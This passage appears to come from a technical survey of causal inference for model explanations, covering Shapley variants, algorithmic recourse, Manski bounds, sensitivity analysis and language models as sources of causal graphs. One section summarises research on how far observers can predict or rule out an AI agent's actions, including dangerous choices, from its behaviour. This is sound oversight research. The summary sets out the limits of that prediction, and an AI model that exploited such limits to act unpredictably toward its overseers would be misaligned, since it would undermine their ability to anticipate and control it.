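Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. For two variables A and B without hidden causes, A → B and A ← B are Markov equivalent. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three variables. In X1 → X2 → X3, X1 ← X2 ← X3 and X1 ← X2 → X3, the outer variables are independent once the analyst holds X2 fixed, so no independence test can distinguish the three graphs. The graph X1 → X2 ← X3 is different because X1 and X3 are independent until the analyst holds X2 fixed. Circles and horizontal bars were related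 to triangles as X1 and X3 are to X2 in this last graph.

In general, two graphs without hidden causes are Markov equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unjoined variables meet. Three variables that are all joined to one another can have six equivalent graphs. A chain of 20 variables in which no arrows meet has 20, one for each variable that could be the starting point. (The graph that FCI draws summarises a similar set, with hidden causes allowed.)

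Extra assumptions can narrow the choice. For example, some methods infer the causal direction from the shape of the random noise, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption about noise. An experiment is more dependable. If the lender paid off the debts of some randomly chosen applicants and their savings later grew, the first story would be right.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a result that goes far beyond the direction of arrows. They separate questions into three layers called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers observations, such as how many people who took a drug survived. Doing covers interventions, such as how many would survive if everyone took it. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

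One of their examples has a different answer at each layer. A quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease. Resistant people tend to have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Among the patients who died untreated, the drug would have saved about 2%. No experiment can measure this last figure directly, because that would require treating patients who have already died.

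The causal hierarchy theorem shows that for almost every structural causal model, another model produces exactly the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about interventions. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random has probability zero of being an exception. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the information about interventions that even unlimited observations leave out. In the family of models it examines, that missing information grows with the square of the number of variables.

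The theorem doesn't rule out answering particular questions. An analyst who knows that a classifier's output can't change its inputs has causal knowledge that isn't in her data table. Sani and colleagues used this fact to help interpret the graph for the shapes, and some explanation methods need little causal knowledge beyond it.

### Effects that need only the last arrows

Li, Tran and colleagues define the explanatory causal effect of a feature by an ideal experiment. Someone sets the feature to 1 and then to 0, while holding every other feature at chosen values x′, and records the difference in the output:

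ECE(X_i, Y | x′) = P(Y = 1 | do(X_i = 1), do(X′ = x′)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X_i = 0), do(X′ = x′))

They prove that under their assumptions an analyst can calculate this from logs. If the feature is a direct cause of the output, the effect is

P(Y = 1 | X_i = 1, p′) − P(Y = 1 | X_i = 0, p′)

where p′ stands for the values of the other direct causes. If it is not a direct cause, the effect is zero. The analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect one another. She needs only the direct causes of the output, and because the output has no effects on the list, these are simply the variables that stay associated with it whatever else she holds fixed. Finding them is feasible with a few thousand variables, whereas the number of possible complete graphs quickly becomes unmanageable.

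The same idea, applied to the lender's score, gives 2 points for A and 3 for B in all three stories. It has the advantage of not requiring us to know the arrow's direction, but only because it measures just the direct effect of each feature. The 2 points leave out the effect of any savings an applicant might build up once her debts are gone. A feature that acts only through other features gets zero, as severe illness did in the invented hospital.

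The search for direct causes can also miss features that matter only in combination. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated inputs is present, and each is present half the time, neither input alone is associated with the output. Li, Tran and colleagues therefore also test combinations of features that occur often enough in the data.

Their proof assumes that the list contains every common cause, and they say the method doesn't cover hidden ones. If savings were missing from the lender's list, the method would give A an effect of 3.8 in all three stories, by the formula for omitted concepts. This would be the right total effect only in the first story.

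### Shapley values when only part of the order is known

Some explanation methods try to include the indirect effects without a complete graph. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features, so the full causal model is almost never available. But people usually know some of the causal order, for example that age comes before education. Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which the features could be added, while asymmetric Shapley values average only over the orders that add known causes before their effects. If no causal knowledge is available, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

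They tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, native country and race be added before the other eight features, which included education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network uses. Sex accounted for about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy, which is a lot given that always guessing the more common answer would be right 76% of the time. The asymmetric value includes what sex predicts through other features, so changing only the entry for sex might have little effect on the prediction.

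The lender's score shows how much the order matters. For an applicant with savings and no debts, there are again 2.5 points to divide. The table compares asymmetric Shapley values with the method from *Causal Shapley Values*, which intervenes on features and lets the variables they affect change.

| Assumed story | Total effect of A | Asymmetric credit to A and B | Causal credit to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
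| A causes B | 3.8 | 1.90 and 0.60 | 1.45 and 1.05 |
| B causes A | 2 | 0.40 and 2.10 | 0.70 and 1.80 |
| Another factor causes both | 2 | 1.15 and 1.35 | 1.00 and 1.50 |

Reversing the arrow cuts A's asymmetric credit from 1.90 to 0.40. In the last row, the asymmetric method has no order to impose and uses only conditioning, so A gets some credit for savings that it didn't cause. *Causal Shapley Values* makes the more general criticism that asymmetric values are the same whether two features affect each other or merely share a hidden cause.

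Asymmetric values can also change when someone adds an arrow that has no effect. For example, a model might output 1 if exactly one of two unrelated inputs is present. When the output is 1, it is ½ above average, and each input gets a credit of ¼. If an expert states that the first input precedes the second, the calculation must always add the first input first. Knowing that input alone doesn't help to predict the output, so its credit drops to 0 and the second input's rises to ½, even though the model and the data are the same.

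The method from *Causal Shapley Values* doesn't have this problem, because it still averages over all orders. When people know only part of the causal order, it groups the features whose order is unknown and draws arrows only between groups. The user must also state whether each group is confounded. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that includes this method, and *CAGE* (2024) uses similar groups to rank the features of a whole model. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) makes asymmetric values faster to calculate when the graph is a tree. With all of these methods, the user still needs to know whether a hidden common cause exists, because the software can't check. In the lender's example, a user who puts A and B in one group and calls it confounded gets a credit of 1.00 for A, and a user who doesn't gets 1.15.

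### Keeping every possible graph

An analyst who doesn't know the direction of an arrow can calculate the effect under each graph that fits and report all the results. For the lender, she would report that clearing debts adds either 2 or 3.8 points. An average weighted by her confidence would be less useful. If she thinks it 70% likely that A causes B and 30% likely that B causes A, the average is 3.26, which is wrong under both graphs.

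An applicant can't tell what to do from a list of possible effects. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for advice that works under every graph. Their opening example is a mortgage applicant whose debts may keep her from saving or whose savings may reduce her debts. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debts takes only slightly more effort and succeeds under both. Under the lender's score, someone who clears her debts and builds up savings also gets 5 points whichever way the arrow between them points.

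Sometimes no action works under every graph in the set. If a score depends only on savings, and an applicant can change only her debts, clearing them may help if debts affect savings but can't help if savings affect debts instead. Li, Sinnott and colleagues therefore offer two methods. One requires an action to work under every graph, and the other requires it to work under a chosen share of them. Both estimate each graph's equations from data and allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

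The tests used simulated data with known equations. In one experiment, a chain of 20 variables left 20 possible graphs, and 1,000 people needed advice. The table shows the results when an action had to work under all of the graphs and when it had to work under 80% of them.

| Requirement | People who received advice | People for whom it worked |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| At least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

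Relaxing the requirement gave more people advice but helped fewer of them, because the true graph was often one of the four under which the advice was allowed to fail. All 436 recommendations passed a second check against the estimated models. Advice can evidently pass every check an analyst can run and still fail more than half the time.

The strict requirement can leave many people without advice. In a loan example based partly on real data, applicants could not change their savings directly. With four possible graphs, 200 of 1,000 applicants received advice that worked under all of them. When Li, Sinnott and colleagues allowed the arrow between income and savings to point either way, there were eight possible graphs and the number fell to 19. Uncertainty about one arrow, which an expert could have settled easily, therefore left about 180 more people without advice that worked under every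 graph. The relaxed method, which required advice to work under only half of the eight graphs, was clearly better here and still gave advice to 202 people.

These results come from fairly favorable conditions. Li, Sinnott and colleagues supplied a set of graphs that included the true one and assumed no hidden common causes. They used chains in their larger experiments because the number of equivalent graphs can otherwise grow exponentially. If the true graph isn't in the set, even advice that works under every graph in it may fail.

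### Asking people

Experts can often supply an arrow's direction, but they don't always agree. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti et al., 2025) collects four causal graphs that experts had recently drawn. For one about Alzheimer's disease, five experts each drew a graph. Their graphs differed substantially, and the final version kept every arrow that at least two experts had drawn, even if the other three had left it out.

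Experts can also correct a graph over several rounds. In repeated sessions and group workshops, between 7 and 12 specialists built a graph of how COVID-19 affects the lungs, and independent experts then did a final check. For a study of bus delays in Sweden, nobody knew the true graph, so experts listed some arrows that must exist and some that can't. A partial list like this is easier to defend than a complete graph, and the methods for partial orders can use it.

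A well-chosen question to an expert can settle the direction of many arrows at once. Suppose 20 variables form a chain and 20 graphs are consistent with the data. If an expert says that the tenth variable causes the eleventh, every later arrow must point the same way, because otherwise two arrows would meet at one variable, which the data rule out. This leaves 10 graphs. By always asking about the arrow nearest the middle of what remains, the analyst needs at most five answers. A star, in which one central variable is joined to 19 others, also has 20 possible graphs, but it may take 19 answers, because learning that the centre causes one of the others rules out only one graph.

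With so few questions, one wrong answer can reverse several arrows. Suppose the chain starts at the fifteenth variable, and the expert wrongly says that the tenth causes the eleventh but answers every later question correctly. The analyst will conclude that the chain starts at the tenth variable, with five arrows reversed. She can't detect the error from the data, because all 20 graphs fit equally well, or from the expert's answers, because they don't contradict each other.

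### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on far more medical and economic text than any panel of experts has read, and querying them takes little effort. Mahadevan (2025), in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models*, had a language model produce causal statements about archaeology, economics, medicine and other subjects, and used software to assemble them into graphs. One run turned 90,016 statements into 57,390 relations between 54,514 concepts. Mahadevan has not tested these relations against data or experiments, and describes them as hypotheses. They may help find variables that nobody has listed, which would serve the concept and relation discovery that Karimi calls for. A wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to check, but a relation used directly in an explanation should meet a higher standard.

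Early tests suggested that language models could meet such a standard, but the tests used well-known graphs that the models had probably seen in training. One is Asia, a small textbook graph about smoking, lung disease and a visit to Asia. Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the names of well-known and newly collected graphs and asked it to list each graph's variables. Reasoning about causes can't help with this task, so a good answer is strong evidence of memorisation. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.75 for Asia, 1.00 for three of the five other well-known graphs, and 0 for the four newly collected graphs.

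They then compared three ways of finding the arrows in the new graphs. PC is a relative of FCI that assumes there are no hidden common causes. The second method asks a language model about the variables and ignores the data. The third runs PC on the data but forbids it to delete any connection that the language model has proposed. These are the F1 scores for arrows:

| Method | COVID-19 in the lungs | Alzheimer's disease | Bus delays | COVID-19 complications |
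|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Language model | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC with the language model's arrows | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The language model had scored 0.93 on the Asia graph. Combining it with data helped on all four new graphs, but only slightly on the last, which has 63 variables and 138 arrows. The other three have 11 variables each.

The scores don't show that the two methods make different kinds of mistakes. The graph of COVID-19 in the lungs has 20 arrows. The reported rates imply that the language model proposed about 10, 9 of them right, while the combined method proposed about 25, 16 of them right. Someone who wants the fullest graph will prefer the combined method, but someone who will use individual arrows to advise patients may prefer the language model.

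Some of the data also favoured the methods that used data. Where the original measurements weren't available, Srivastava and colleagues simulated data from the experts' graph, so the data could not conflict with that graph. The language models were of GPT-4's generation. Newer ones may do better, but they may also have been trained on the new graphs, so Srivastava and colleagues suggest collecting fresh graphs every year.

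More recent checks for memorisation give mixed results. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes asking gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, for the arrows of five graphs by name. The model reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly, leaving out one variable, and showed little or no memory of the others. *DMCD* (2026) reports no evidence that memory explains the results of its own method, which starts from descriptions of the variables. The language model could not identify the papers that the graphs came from, and the method depended on having the descriptions. This dependence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had memorised a graph by its variables' names would also fail without them.

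A model that has memorised causal facts can still be useful, for example to an analyst who wants to know whether smoking causes lung cancer. But high scores on well-known causal graphs are little evidence of how well the model will do on questions about one hospital's scanners or one lender's form, where the answer may not be in any text.

### How a wrong arrow gets into the explanation

A mistake in the supplied knowledge usually can't be detected from the finished explanation. A wrong arrow moves credit from one feature to another without changing the total, which is 2.5 in every row of the table of Shapley values. If savings reduce debts but the analyst draws the arrow the other way, A's causal credit is 1.45 instead of 0.70, and nothing in the bar chart reveals the error.

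Such mistakes are harder to notice when an algorithm chooses the arrows. The method in *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns a graph with the PC algorithm, adjusts each feature's credit for the strength of its causal paths to the output, and then rescales the credits. In the example where an unrecorded well-paid job leads to both savings and freedom from debt, PC would connect those two features but leave the direction open. Whichever direction the analyst then chose, one of the features would get credit for an influence that doesn't exist.

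The combined method of Srivastava and colleagues has a related weakness. It keeps any connection the language model proposed, even if the data show that the two variables are independent, so evidence can't remove the model's false connections. Telling the method which arrows are missing can help or hurt. For the bus delays, supplying arrows that experts had ruled out raised its F1 score from 0.67 to 0.70. For Alzheimer's disease, Srivastava and colleagues instead ruled out arrows at random from those the language model hadn't proposed. Ruling out three quarters of these arrows lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.54.

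Analysts can make their assumptions easier to check by publishing the graph with the explanation and marking who or what supplied each arrow. The lender can reverse the one uncertain arrow and repeat the calculation in minutes, which shows that A's total effect could be 2 or 3.8. Li, Sinnott and colleagues similarly recommend that advice come with a list of the graphs under which it fails. If an applicant learns that the advice fails when her savings reduce her debts, rather than her debts affecting her savings, she may be able to tell which is true.

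## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when confounding cannot be excluded

An analyst who can neither edit a model's inputs nor rule out a hidden common cause can still report bounds, the smallest and largest values of the causal quantity that fit the data and the assumptions. She can also run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change her conclusion.

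### A range in place of a number

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a steady job (X = 1). The lender's model approves 80% of them and 30% of the others. An analyst wants to know what share the model would approve (Y = 1) if everyone had a steady job, written P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

For the half who already have a steady job, the intervention changes nothing. They contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the answer. Nobody has seen the other half with steady jobs. At worst the model would approve none of them, and at best all of them, so they contribute between 0 and 0.5. The approval rate would therefore be between 0.4 and 0.9. If nobody had a steady job, the same reasoning gives a known contribution of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and a rate between 0.15 and 0.65. In general,

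P(Y = 1, X = x) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) ≤ P(Y = 1, X = x) + 1 − P(X = x)

The effect of a steady job is the difference between the two rates, which is at least 0.4 − 0.65 = −0.25 and at most 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. This range includes the naive comparison, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, but it also includes zero. When cause and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the range is always exactly 1 wide and always includes zero. Without data the effect could be anything from −1 to 1, so the records halve the range, but on their own they can't show whether the effect is positive or negative. The economist Charles Manski and the epidemiologist James Robins developed bounds of this kind around 1990.

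The invented hospitals from the first section show why such a wide range is justified. Both had the same table of fluid and flags, from which the formula gives an effect between −0.26 and 0.74. The true effect was 0 in one hospital and 0.48 in the other.

Domain knowledge can narrow the range. If the analyst assumes that a steady job never causes anyone to be denied, the lowest possible effect rises from −0.25 to 0. She may also assume that the people who now have steady jobs would be approved at least as often as the others, whether both groups had steady jobs or neither did. The highest possible effect is then the naive estimate of 0.5. Both assumptions sound reasonable for loans, but she can't confirm either from her table.

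### Why advice can fail

To tell rejected applicants what to change, a lender needs more than an average. It also has to predict how one change in a person's life would affect the model's other inputs. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example with income and spending, restated here in dollars. A lender approves anyone whose monthly income exceeds her spending by at least $1,000. An applicant earns $1,000 and spends $500, so she seems to need another $500. But people who earn more also tend to spend more. If she spends half of any raise, she needs a raise of $1,000. If she spends all of it, no raise will help.

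The lender has to estimate this share from its records, and a hidden common cause can distort the estimate. Suppose some applicants once took a course that taught them to budget and helped them find better-paid work, and nobody recorded who took it. High earners in the records then spend relatively little. The lender estimates that people spend 20% of a raise, when a raise actually leads everyone to spend 50% of it. It tells the applicant to earn $625 more, because 80% of $625 is the missing $500. She does, but her spending rises by $312.50, so her surplus is only $812.50 and the lender rejects her again.

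The lender knew its own approval rule exactly, so the whole error came from its picture of the applicant.

### Equations that nobody knows

Advice on how to get a different decision from a model can fail even without hidden common causes. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if the attribute a person changes affects any others, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee the result without the true structural equations.

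Even randomised experiments can leave an individual's counterfactual outcome undetermined. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim give a simple example. A lender approves applicants whose score W is at least 1. The score depends on X, which is 1 if the applicant has taken some action and 0 otherwise, and on a personal factor U, which is distributed symmetrically around zero. In one world, W = X + U. In another, W = U for people who haven't taken the action and W = 1 − U for people who have, so those who score highest without it score lowest with it. Observational data and experimental results would be the same in both worlds. But an applicant who hasn't taken the action and scores 0.5 would reach 1.5 by taking it in the first world, and would stay at 0.5 in the second. To tell the worlds apart, we would have to observe the same person with and without the action, all else being equal.

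Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for advice that will probably work. They offer two methods, and both require a known causal graph. The first assumes that each attribute is some unknown function of its causes plus bell-shaped random noise. Instead of picking the one function that fits best, it averages over many functions that fit, using a Gaussian process. The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It looks at the average effect of the action on people who share the applicant's unaffected attributes. Both methods recommend the cheapest action that satisfies

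expected score ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of the score)

where 0.5 is the approval threshold and a larger γ demands a wider safety margin.

They tested the methods on a simulated loan problem with seven variables, modelled on a German credit dataset. The table gives the results for a lender that uses logistic regression. Cost is the size of the recommended change relative to each attribute's range in the data.

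| Equations used for the advice | Advice worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| Single best linear fit | 19% | 15.4% |
| Single best curved fit | 41% | 15.6% |
| Average over many functions | 100% | 18.0% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

The smallest change that would get an applicant approved leaves them exactly at the threshold, so a small error in the equations is enough for a rejection. This is why advice based on the linear fit could be almost right about the amount of change needed and still fail four times out of five. With two other kinds of lending model, the linear fit's advice worked for 80% and 94% of applicants. Li, Sinnott and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, in one simulation with a known graph and curved equations. Advice based on linear fits worked for 65% of recipients, and advice based on Gaussian processes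 worked for 99%.

These results don't show that the methods work when there is a hidden common cause, because both studies assumed there was none. The safety margin depends on how much the score could vary according to the fitted model, and it doesn't measure whether the fit is biased. In the budgeting example, a margin would have helped only if it happened to add at least $375 to the recommended amount. Karimi and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption of no hidden common cause in future work, for example by using bounds.

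### Bounds on whether advice will work

von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, took up this suggestion. They needed a way to search through every possible hidden cause without knowing what any of them is, and they used one that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl had published in 1994.

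Suppose the lender's model approves everyone with savings and nobody else, and a steady job can lead to savings. However complicated someone's hidden circumstances are, her savings can respond to a job in only four ways:

- she has savings with or without the job
- she has none either way
- she has savings only with the job
- she has savings only without it

Since each person also has or lacks a job, there are eight types of people. The records show that 40% of applicants have a job and savings, 10% have a job but no savings, 15% have savings but no job, and 35% have neither. Any division of applicants into the eight types that adds up to these four figures is possible. Finding the lowest and highest expected score that an action would bring across these divisions is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The lender can then recommend the cheapest action whose lowest expected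 score is above 0.5.

The result is less helpful than it sounds if a hidden cause may link every pair of attributes, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call full confounding. Take an applicant with neither a job nor savings. The records show that 35% of applicants are in her position, but not how many of them would have savings if they had a job. The chance that a job would bring her savings could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

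This is true in general and follows from their equations, although they don't point it out. Each type of person produces exactly one record, so the data determine only how many people share the applicant's record. The lowest expected score is the score she would get if her other attributes responded in the least favourable way the causal graph allows. Advice passes the test only if the model would approve her however those attributes responded, as it would if a steady job were enough by itself. The bounds on the average over all applicants were narrower because half of them already had jobs, and the lender had seen what happened to them.

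Knowing where hidden causes lie can narrow the range considerably. Suppose experts are sure that no hidden cause affects both jobs and savings. People with and without jobs are then comparable, so 80% of all applicants would have savings if they had a job, and 30% would if they didn't. At least 50% would therefore have savings only with a job. They are all among the 70% who would have no savings without a job, so a job would bring savings to at least 50/70, or 71%, of rejected applicants without jobs. The range is now 71% to 100%.

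The new part of their paper is an intermediate case, partial confounding. Suppose the model approves people with a steady job who have either savings or no debts. Hidden causes may link jobs and savings, but experts rule out hidden causes involving debts. As before, 80% of people with a job are free of debt, compared with 30% of people without one. An applicant with debts and no job or savings then has at least a 71% chance of approval if she finds a job. Under full confounding, her lowest possible chance would be zero.

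Von Kügelgen and colleagues report that the bounds are typically tighter with partial than with full confounding, and that they sometimes found actions whose lowest expected score was above 0.5. They call this evidence preliminary and give no figures. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of causes and levels. A yes-or-no attribute with three yes-or-no causes can respond to them in 256 ways, and a five-level attribute with two five-level causes in about 3 × 10^17. All attributes must have a limited number of values, so the lender would have to sort incomes into bands. Under partial confounding, the unknown shares are also multiplied together, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

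### The second application

An applicant who follows advice applies again months later, when other things in her life may have changed. Plečko and colleagues build this into their account of recourse. In their main example, a student's exam score is

attendance at office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

and the pass mark is 1. A student who didn't attend scores 0, and the university advises her to attend and retake the exam. If ability, stress and sleep all stayed the same, attending would raise her score to exactly 1, and she would certainly pass. But only ability is likely to stay the same. If she has new, random levels of stress and sleep at the second exam, her chance of passing is 50%.

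The university could do better if it knew her hidden traits. If her ability were 1 on a scale where 0 is average, her chance would be about 92%. (The paper gives 76%, but its calculation counts ability once where the formula counts it twice.)

This makes it valuable to have records of the same people before and after they acted on advice, a new kind of evidence that Plečko and colleagues call recourse data. With these records, the lender can test one common assumption about how a person's first and second results are related and, if the assumption is wrong, learn the relationship directly from the data.

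Plečko and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes, and recourse data might not reveal one. People who follow the advice may differ from those who don't. For example, their families may support them while they look for a better job, and that support may also increase their savings. A lender could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which rejected applicants get help following the advice.

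### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Bounds without assumptions allow for hidden causes of any strength, including some that nobody would find credible. Sensitivity analysis puts a limit on the strength and shows how the conclusion changes as the limit rises. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, mention two prominent versions, by the statisticians Zhiqiang Tan and Paul Rosenbaum. Tan's version compares the odds that someone has X = 1, given a hidden cause U, with the odds in the whole group:

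1/Λ ≤ odds(X = 1 | U) / odds(X = 1) ≤ Λ

If Λ (lambda) is 1, the hidden cause has no influence on X. If Λ is 2, knowing the hidden cause could at most double or halve the odds that X = 1. By Bayes' theorem, people with any given value of the hidden cause are also at most Λ times as common among people with X = 1 as among people with X = 0, and vice versa.

The lender's model rejects 20% of people with steady jobs. With Λ = 2, it would reject between 10% and 40% of the people without steady jobs if they had them, so it would approve at least 60%. The model approves 30% of people without steady jobs, so it would approve at most 60% of the people with steady jobs if they didn't have them. The overall approval rate would then be at least 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 if everyone had a steady job, and at most 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45 if no one did. A steady job therefore raises the chance of approval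 by at least 25 percentage points. The table repeats this calculation for other values of Λ.

| Λ | Lowest effect (points) | Highest effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 38 | 58 |
| 2 | 25 | 63 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 68 |
| 5 | −10 | 70 |
| no limit | −25 | 75 |

A hidden cause could explain away the whole effect if Λ were 3.5. For example, suppose only people with family money have savings, and that money also helps them find steady jobs. In that case, 80% of people with steady jobs have family money, compared with 30% of those without steady jobs. People without family money are 3.5 times as common among those without steady jobs (70% against 20%). Giving everyone a steady job would leave the approval rate at 55%, the share of applicants with family money.

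The same table can test a claim about fairness. Suppose the first section's auditor, who compared a lender's decisions by neighbourhood, finds approval rates of 80% and 30% in two areas with equal numbers of applicants. Her claim that the model penalises people for their address could be wrong if a hidden cause such as family money has a strength of 3.5 or more.

Sensitivity analysis can also test an explanation stated in terms of concepts. In the first invented hospital, a hidden cause could account for the whole difference in flag rates if Λ were 74/26, or about 2.8. Severe illness is strong enough, because it is four times as common among patients with fluid as among patients without fluid.

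An analyst can't calculate Λ for a hidden cause they don't know about. The usual substitute is to measure how strongly the recorded variables are related to X and ask whether a hidden one is likely to be more strongly related. If age, the strongest recorded variable, had a ratio of 1.3, a result that survives up to 2.8 would look fairly safe, but the records may lack the most important variable. The strength of a hidden cause also depends on the version of the method. Rosenbaum's version compares two people with each other instead of with the whole group. People with family money have odds of 8 to 3 of having a steady job, and people without it have odds of 2 to 7, so family money has a strength of 9.3 on his scale.

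### Predicting what an agent will do

Bellot, Richens and Everitt use bounds to study AI agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. An observer has watched an agent make decisions in one setting and wants to predict what it will do in another. For example, she may want to know whether she can rule out a dangerous action.

They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, a structural causal model of its surroundings, and always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the outcomes of each decision are correct in the original setting. The observer knows these outcomes too, but she can't see the world model, and many different world models may fit everything she has seen.

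The new setting differs in that someone has fixed a variable Z at some value z. Let Y be the agent's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P_d stand for the probabilities when the agent makes decision d. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out decision d* if, for some other decision d,

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) − [ P_d*(Z = z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z) ] > 0

This version applies when the utility is yes-or-no and the agent sees no other information about the case before deciding. The first term is the lowest expected utility of d in the new setting, and the bracket is the highest expected utility of d*. These are the same bounds as for the lender, with Z in place of the job. The condition is also necessary. If no other decision d satisfies it, some world model that fits all the observations makes d* at least as good as the alternatives, so the observer can't exclude d*.

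In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease related to blood pressure (Z). Z is 1 for 40% of patients under either treatment. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half. Doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1, for whom treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice.

A hidden factor, such as the patient's fitness, may affect both blood pressure and the outcome. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match every observation. In one, once Z is fixed at 1, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so an agent with this model would choose treatment 0. The models disagree about the patients whose Z would normally be 0, and nobody has observed these patients with Z = 1.

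The utility of treatment 1 is between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and that of treatment 0 over treatment 1 as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the same success rates, she could rule out treatment 0 if Z were naturally 1 for more than two thirds of patients, because she would then have seen enough patients in the condition that the new drug creates.

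Weakening the assumptions about the agent makes prediction harder. The table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment in variations of the same example. A value of −1 means that the observations are uninformative.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs are exactly right in the old setting | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
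| It pursues its own idea of health, which is at least 90% likely to be met when the official measure is | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

Observers learn even less about whether an agent means to be fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair from the agent's perspective if the agent believes its utility would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The records never show what would have happened to a person in another group, just as the lender's records never show a jobless applicant with a job. The possible values of the gap between the two utilities therefore always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. An observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

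Assumptions about where the hidden common causes lie can make an agent more predictable. Suppose the observer also knows whether each patient exercises, and assumes that no hidden common cause links blood pressure and the outcome among patients with the same exercise habits. Then the success rates she has seen in each exercise group when Z is 1 also apply when a drug fixes Z at 1. She still doesn't know how many patients would exercise in the new setting, because changing their blood pressure may change their habits.

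For example, suppose that Z is again 1 for 40% of patients and that half of these patients exercise. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment 1 works for 90% of those who exercise and 60% of those who don't, while treatment 0 works for 50% and 40%. Without the new assumption, the utility of treatment 1 is between 0.30 and 0.90, and that of treatment 0 is between 0.18 and 0.78, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the assumption, the only uncertainty is the share of all patients who exercise, which is between 20% and 80%. The utility is then between 0.66 and 0.84 for treatment 1 and between 0.42 and 0.48 for treatment 0, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

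This prediction holds only if the agent shares the observer's assumption. Grounding covers only the effects of the agent's own decisions, so an agent may believe in a hidden link between blood pressure and recovery that doesn't exist. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the observer could tell the agent there is no such link, so it can update its world model. If the agent doesn't make this update, it may still choose treatment 0.

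## Missing variables in explanations of a network's internals

A researcher who has a network's weights can see everything in it, unlike the observer in the treatment example, who couldn't see the agent's world model. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer calculates new numbers, called activations, from earlier ones. The researcher can record every activation, or overwrite any of them and let the rest of the calculation run. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses this access to find out how networks produce their outputs.

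Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability a successful example of exact causal discovery on a model's computation graph. This is right for the raw numbers the model computes. The code determines which numbers feed into which, so the direction of every arrow is known, and the weights supply the structural equations. The only outside influences are the input and any random numbers the program draws, so there are no hidden common causes.

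Karimi adds that people can't follow billions of numbers and need to group them into a few variables they understand. This grouping can leave out variables again. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers often study because of its size, calculates 3,072 activations per word in one part of one layer. An explanation of how it completes a sentence may mention five or six variables. The rest of the network still runs and can affect both those variables and the output. Sani and colleagues had the same problem when they moved from pixels to concepts.

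### An earlier component that drives both

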